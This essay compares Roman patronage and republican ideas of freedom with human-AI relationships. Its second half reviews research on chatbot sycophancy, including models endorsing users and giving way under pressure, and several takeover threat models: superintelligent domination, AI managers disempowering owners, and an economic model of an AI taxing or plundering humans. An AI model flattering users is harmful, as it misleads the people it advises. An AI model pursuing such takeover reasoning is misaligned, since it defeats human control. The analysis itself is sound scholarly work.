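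Horace then tells a fable about a thin fox that squeezes into a corn bin, eats its fill and cannot get out again. A weasel tells it that it must be as thin as when it came in to get back through the hole. Horace offers to give everything back if anyone applies this story to him, and he invites Maecenas to test the offer: "see if I could cheerfully return your gifts". He also recalls how Telemachus, the son of Ulysses, turned down a gift of horses because his rocky island had no room for them to run.

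The fable is a good general argument that comfort keeps a dependant from leaving, and that he is free only if he can live as he did before. Horace could say this more easily than most, because he had held a paid post as a treasury clerk before Maecenas took him up. He was also famous, and Augustus did not punish him for declining to become his private secretary. A man who had no trade, or was too old to go back to one, could not simply return to his earlier life.

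Volteius Mena, the auctioneer ruined by a farm, loses his independence in small steps. At first he is content with his modest business, his humble friends and his own home. Philippus, the advocate, notices him cleaning his nails in a barber's booth and invites him to dinner out of curiosity. Mena refuses. The next morning Philippus greets him in the street, and Mena apologises for not having called at his house. Philippus forgives him on condition that he comes to dinner that day. Soon Mena is calling on him every morning. Philippus then gives him 7,000 sesterces towards the farm and offers to lend him 7,000 more.

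Nobody forces Mena to do anything, and each step looks like kindness. But after thieves take his sheep, disease kills his goats and his crops fail, he can't return to his old life without help from his patron, Philippus. He has given up his business and may owe money to Philippus, who talked him into farming. Horace concludes that anyone who finds he was better off before should go back quickly. This advice comes too late for Mena, and Horace does not say whether Philippus helped him.

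*Friends by Force*, a conference paper on the poem, argues that Horace meant Mena to resemble himself and his father, and was commenting ironically on a friendship he could not refuse. There are certainly likenesses, since Horace's father had collected payments at auctions, and Maecenas had given Horace a farm in the Sabine country, whose soil Mena eagerly praises. But Horace may have drawn the likeness to point out the difference. Philippus laughed as he watched Mena, while Horace trusted Maecenas to take the story well. Either way, Horace pre-empted the charge that he was trapped on the farm by offering to return it.

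### Living at another's discretion

Even if Maecenas took it well, some philosophers would say that Horace's freedom should not have depended on Maecenas's good temper. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived this argument in the 1990s and traced it to Roman writers. They hold that a man is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with him at will, even if that person never does, whereas most modern people think he is free as long as nobody interferes with him. Pettit calls this power domination. A slave lives under it even if his master is gentle and lets him do as he likes.

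Cicero wrote much the same in his political works. In *On the Republic*, he says that liberty lies in having no master, not in having a just one. In a speech against Antony in 43 BC, he says that even if a master gives no trouble, it is wretched that he can if he wants to. Cicero was talking about kings and tyrants, and did not apply the idea to his own clients.

Skinner and Pettit also explain why dependence produces flattery. A man whose living depends on another's goodwill has to watch that person's mood. He laughs at poor jokes and keeps his objections to himself, even if he is never threatened. He has to do this even with a kind patron, to make sure that the patron stays kind. Pettit suggests testing freedom by whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Lucian's scholar fails this test from his first dinner, where he is afraid to ask for wine.

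Roman lawyers considered clients free. Lampe cites the jurist Proculus, who says that our clients are free men although they are not our equals in authority, rank or power. He was right about the law, since a patron could not sell a freeborn client, beat him or stop him from moving to another town. Usually he could only stop helping, and it seems odd to say that a man dominates others just because he can refuse to help them.

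Whether these friendships served the client depended on what else he could do. If his children were hungry and only one patron would lend him money, that patron's power to refuse was close to a power to command, whereas a client with ten possible lenders would merely be disappointed by one refusal. Wallace-Hadrill's patrons therefore dominated their clients, because they controlled the only access to things people needed. A patron had much less power over a client who could easily leave. The republican objection is thus compatible with Scott's theory, since the same alternatives that improve a client's terms also reduce the patron's power over him.

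Custom and competition put real limits on what a patron could do. Romans despised a man who let his clients down, and a client could often serve several patrons at once, as some Frenchmen later did. Lampe adds that even a freedman, who could not leave his former owner, could take an additional patron. But a bad reputation restrained a patron only if people who mattered to him heard about his behaviour and cared, and Verres was an honoured patron of Sicily, the island he robbed. Competition protected clients better, but mainly those whom several patrons wanted, so it did little for a client who was old and sick.

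Another reply is that refusing a patron could be worse than having one. A poor Roman without a patron was still at the mercy of his landlord, his creditors and the governor, and he had nobody to speak for him. Sthenius depended on the goodwill of his friends at Rome, but that was much better than depending on that of Verres. Accepting a powerful friend was sensible for someone in his position and probably made him freer.

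This is a good reason for a client to accept a patron, but it does not justify a society in which he needs one. Skinner and Pettit can agree that Sthenius chose well and still say that he should have had a court that could stop Verres. Public grain and the secret ballot gave ordinary citizens some security of that kind, and many of the men with the most to offer as patrons opposed both.

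## What have writers on AI drawn from these friendships?

Writers on AI have made little direct use of this history. Of the works discussed here, one short essay applies advice for Renaissance princes to chatbots, and another compares AI companions with patron saints and, through them, with Roman patrons. The others rely on the decline of the landed aristocracy or on general theories of freedom, friendship and trade. The writers disagree about who the patron would be. Some see the human user as a prince with a flattering courtier, some as the dependant of a much more powerful machine, and some as a landowner living on the work of AIs.

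### A courtier for everyone

In *Steering Clear of Sycophants*, published in Genealogies of Modernity, the historian Elizabeth Stice notes that Machiavelli and Erasmus, who disagreed about most things, both warned princes against flatterers. Few people in their time were powerful enough to attract flatterers. Now, she says, anyone with a chatbot has one that is always available and never tires. People use it as a companion and adviser, much as a prince used his courtiers. She worries most that a prince who enjoys a flatterer's view of things ends up following the flatterer.

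AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning a model's tendency to agree with or praise its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The best evidence that it does harm comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 language models on three sets of questions and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set was 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

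The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. One version of the model endorsed their actions, and another disapproved. People who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

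The other two experiments asked people to imagine themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. In one, some participants were told that a person had written the reply, and others that an AI had. People thought better of the reply if they believed a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much either way. Fortune (2026) reports that they also rated the flattering and unflattering replies as about equally objective. Cicero's Laelius was confident that a careful man could tell a flatterer from a friend. These people evidently could not, though each had seen only one kind of reply and had nothing to compare it with.

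The study compared flattery with disapproval and had no neutral version, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. It measured what people intended just after reading or talking, not whether they later apologised to anyone. The models it tested, such as GPT-4o, are well behind the ones people use now.

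Machiavelli told princes to show anger when an adviser held back the truth. Users have a similar power, because companies train models partly on the answers that people rate highly. But the participants in the experiment rated the flattering answers higher, so training the model on their ratings would have taught it to flatter them. Stice's remedy is closer to Erasmus's, since she wants to educate everyone as carefully as he wanted to educate princes. She also thinks people can find wisdom only among humans, and that AI does not tell them harsh truths. The second claim goes too far, because the disapproving version in the experiment told people they had behaved badly.

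One of Plutarch's tests, pretending to change your mind, works rather well on a chatbot. A user can describe the same quarrel from the other person's side in a new conversation and see whether the chatbot's verdict changes, without deceiving a friend. Winning an argument with a chatbot proves much less. Laelius's slyest flatterer argues and then gives way, and Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) note in *Alignment Without Understanding* that models which begin by disagreeing often do the same when the user presses them.

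### Flattery without a flatterer

Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, think "sycophant" is the wrong word for a machine. The word meant a malicious informer in ancient Athens and means a flatterer in modern English, and both act with a purpose. A language model, they say, has no interests and gains nothing by pleasing anyone. They prefer to call it complacent, because it lets the user's claims pass unchallenged after training that rewarded agreement. On their view, only the developers can be sycophants. Developers might encourage complacency deliberately to keep users coming back, or produce it by accident, and they could also train against it.

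This objection weakens the comparison with courtiers. Plutarch's flatterer slanders your other friends and disappears when you lose your position. A chatbot has no rivals to fear and is equally pleasant to people whatever their wealth or rank, so it would pass tests meant to detect a flatterer's motives. An AI that pursued its own goals might be different, since it could have a reason to win people's favour.

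But the harm that Cheng and colleagues measured does not depend on the model having a motive, and the company that provides the model may have one. When Martial offered to send his freedman to shout "bravo" at his patron's speeches, the freedman stood to gain little, but Martial hoped to keep a patron. A company is in much the same position as Martial if its users come back more often after its model flatters them. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) calls relationships with AI "layered" because the provider shapes what passes between the user and the machine. The paper's theory covers many kinds of relationship, including hierarchical ones, but it comes from psychology rather than the history of patronage.

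There is also an older argument, from 2020, that AI should imitate a friend because submissive machines are bad for the people who use them. It draws on Aristotle, who distinguished friendships based on admiration for someone's character from those based on pleasure or advantage. A machine cannot return admiration, but it can behave in some ways like a pleasant or useful friend. On this view, people become good by practice, and someone who spends all day giving orders to an artificial slave is practicing the wrong things. He may then start treating other people the same way. A machine that behaved like a friend would sometimes contradict him or tell him off.

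Laelius also wanted friends to rebuke each other, so he would have approved of this machine. It is less clear that the machine would do much good. An adult of settled character probably won't become cruel because his software is obliging. A child who finds that a machine has no feelings to hurt might learn to be rude to it even if it is friendly. The experiments with flattering models give the argument some support, because the machine's replies affected how people intended to treat someone else. But the replies had this effect by agreeing with people, not by obeying them.

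### Living under a friendly superintelligence

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) considers a future in which humans are the dependants. He begins with a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, about computers that got control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow argues that we would not be free under a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, even if we made it friendly, as many people who worry about it hope to do. He applies Philip Pettit's account of domination to pets, since even a kind owner's pet runs about the house only because the owner lets it.

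One objection Sparrow answers is that a friendly AI would interfere only for our own good. He replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can contest its decisions. Another objection is that the AI could ask us what we wanted and do it. Sparrow accepts that AI can serve people as a tool in this way, but we would also need to be able to stop it if it ignored us, and writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power.

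Sparrow thinks that we would be at the mercy of even an AI that was certain never to want to harm us, because it could harm us if it did want to. We would be free only if it were unable to act against us, and he doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence. He adds that fixing its aims for ever would be dangerous if it had misunderstood our interests.

He also predicts that we would learn to pander to it. Dogs and cats work to please us so that we will feed them, and humans might work to please an AI for fear that it would turn against them. Pettit and Skinner expect the same of all dependants. But flattery is worthwhile only if it can change how the powerful party behaves. Du and colleagues observe that people seldom flatter today's AI, probably because they get nothing for it. People would have just as little reason to flatter a superintelligence that was certain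 to stay friendly. They would have more reason if they were unsure of its intentions, and it would then have trouble finding out what they thought, as a Roman patron did.

Sparrow's argument is strongest against people who think that good intentions are enough. But it depends heavily on the assumption that nobody could restrain a superintelligence. People who could switch it off or turn to a rival would be much less at its mercy. He also admits that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to be AI's pets. Sthenius, similarly, was right to accept his Roman friends' protection from Verres. Sparrow takes his theory from Pettit and does not discuss Roman clients or courtiers.

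### Patron saints

SSRC's *Thinking about AI and Saints* (2025) takes a more cheerful view of depending on AI. It uses the work of Peter Brown, a historian of early Christianity, who described saints as "invisible friends" who looked after a person from birth until after death. Brown connected this idea with Roman patronage. Even the humblest person could have a saint as a patron.

The essay attributes a similar hope to Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, who imagines everyone having a tutor, a doctor and a lawyer in their pocket at all hours. It also cites Robert Orsi's study of Catholic women devoted to St Jude. One of them believed that the saint had helped her throughout her life with the sort of problems people now take to chatbots, from getting a date for a school dance to finding a neighbourhood to retire to.

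AI has a real advantage in this comparison because it does not run short of time. Rome had far too few patrons for its poor, but a chatbot can talk to millions of people at once. However, it lacks a patron's influence. Cicero could help his friends' freedmen because a governor would read his letters and wanted to oblige him. A chatbot can draft an excellent letter to a governor, but its signature would carry no weight. Its users also have to worry, as a saint's devotees did not, that a company might change its character or start charging for its help.

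### Humans as landowners

In a third group of comparisons, AIs are the weaker party, at least at first. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) disputes the expectation that humans will stay in charge of an AI-run economy because they will own it. It compares these owners to an aristocracy living on rents. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners had most of the wealth and controlled politics, so they seemed well placed to profit from factories and railways. Within a century or two they had lost most of their power, often without violence.

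The essay gives five reasons why human owners might go the same way:

- New kinds of wealth may matter more than the kinds people own now, as factories came to matter more than farmland.
- Owners cannot simply invest in everything, because much of the growth comes from new firms that outsiders find hard to buy into.
- Owners can't tell exactly how much each new venture is worth, so they will not capture all the gains, and independent AIs could save what is left over.
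- Even small losses add up as the economy grows. If the original owners' share falls by 1% in each round of growth, it halves after 69 rounds. If it falls by half each time, they have about 3% left after five.
- Managers know far more about a business than its shareholders do, and AI managers would also think faster than the humans supposedly supervising them.

The author doesn't expect this to make people poor. They might live much better than they do now while losing control of the economy, as some aristocrats did. David Duvenaud makes a similar comparison in an interview with Wiblin, and adds kings, who once had absolute power and became figureheads.

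One weakness of the comparison is that industrialists and workers could keep what they earned, while an AI that owns nothing and works only for its owner cannot build up a fortune, however productive it is. The essay partly accepts this, since its remedy is to prevent AIs from supporting themselves and pursuing long-term aims independently of people. The freedmen who ran senators' businesses are a closer precedent for the trouble with managers. But their patrons could enforce their claims in Roman courts, and it is unclear who would enforce a human owner's claims against a much more capable AI.

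### What would a superior AI need from people?

Patrons put up with clients because they needed something from them. Candidates needed votes and a crowd, landlords needed tenants, and vain men needed applause. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) asks what an AI that cared nothing for people might still want from them. He imagines one that needs zinc, which humans own, and can either buy it or take it. He considers four situations, each worse for humans than the last.

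If a government can punish an AI for theft, and loses less by punishing it than by tolerating the theft, the AI will trade instead of stealing. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move their production to a rival's territory, so the AI takes only part of what they make. If it has no rivals and people can't leave, it may still tax them instead of taking everything, because people with nothing left have no reason to produce more.

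The choice between taxing and stealing depends on how patient the AI is. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything at once, *s* what it gets in each later year after doing so, and *T* what it gets every year by taxing. Let *δ* be the value it puts on a gain next year compared with the same gain now. It will tax if

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Suppose an AI would gain 100 this year and 10 a year afterwards by taking everything from people, or 40 every year by taxing them. It will tax them if it values next year's gains at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it does not have to die.

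In his last situation, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can then produce just enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing, and a fairly patient AI will pay them in advance to make more. This assumes humanity acts as a single person. In practice, anyone who secretly produced a surplus might hope the AI would steal from someone else.

Roman landlords and governors behaved much as the model predicts. Verres plundered Sicily, which he would leave when his term ended, while Pliny lowered the rents of tenants he would need the following year. Thompson does not use these cases. His examples include Vikings and feudal lords, and he bases his last situation on a study of bandits in west central Africa.

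All this assumes that people make something the AI wants and cannot get more easily without them. Thompson expects this because even an AI that was better than humans at everything might leave simple work to them and spend its own effort on harder problems. But the humans' work might be worth less to the AI than the land and energy they used. In the example above, suppose the AI could take over the mines and get 60 a year from them without human help, instead of 10. It would do better by taking everything, however patient it was, because 60 is more than the 40 it would get in tax.

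Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that harms people only as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests that people might bribe it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needed nothing from them. Even in his better cases, people may be safe without being free. He grants that the AI might enslave them, and says only that it would have a reason to keep productive slaves healthy.

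Today's AI companies need people as customers and as sources of the ratings used in training, and governments still need voters. A superior AI might need none of these, and it would have little need for the kind of crowd that followed a Roman patron to the Forum. Even Augustus kept Rome's free grain, because he expected that if he abolished it, somebody else would bring it back to win popularity. An AI with no rivals would not have that reason to keep feeding people.
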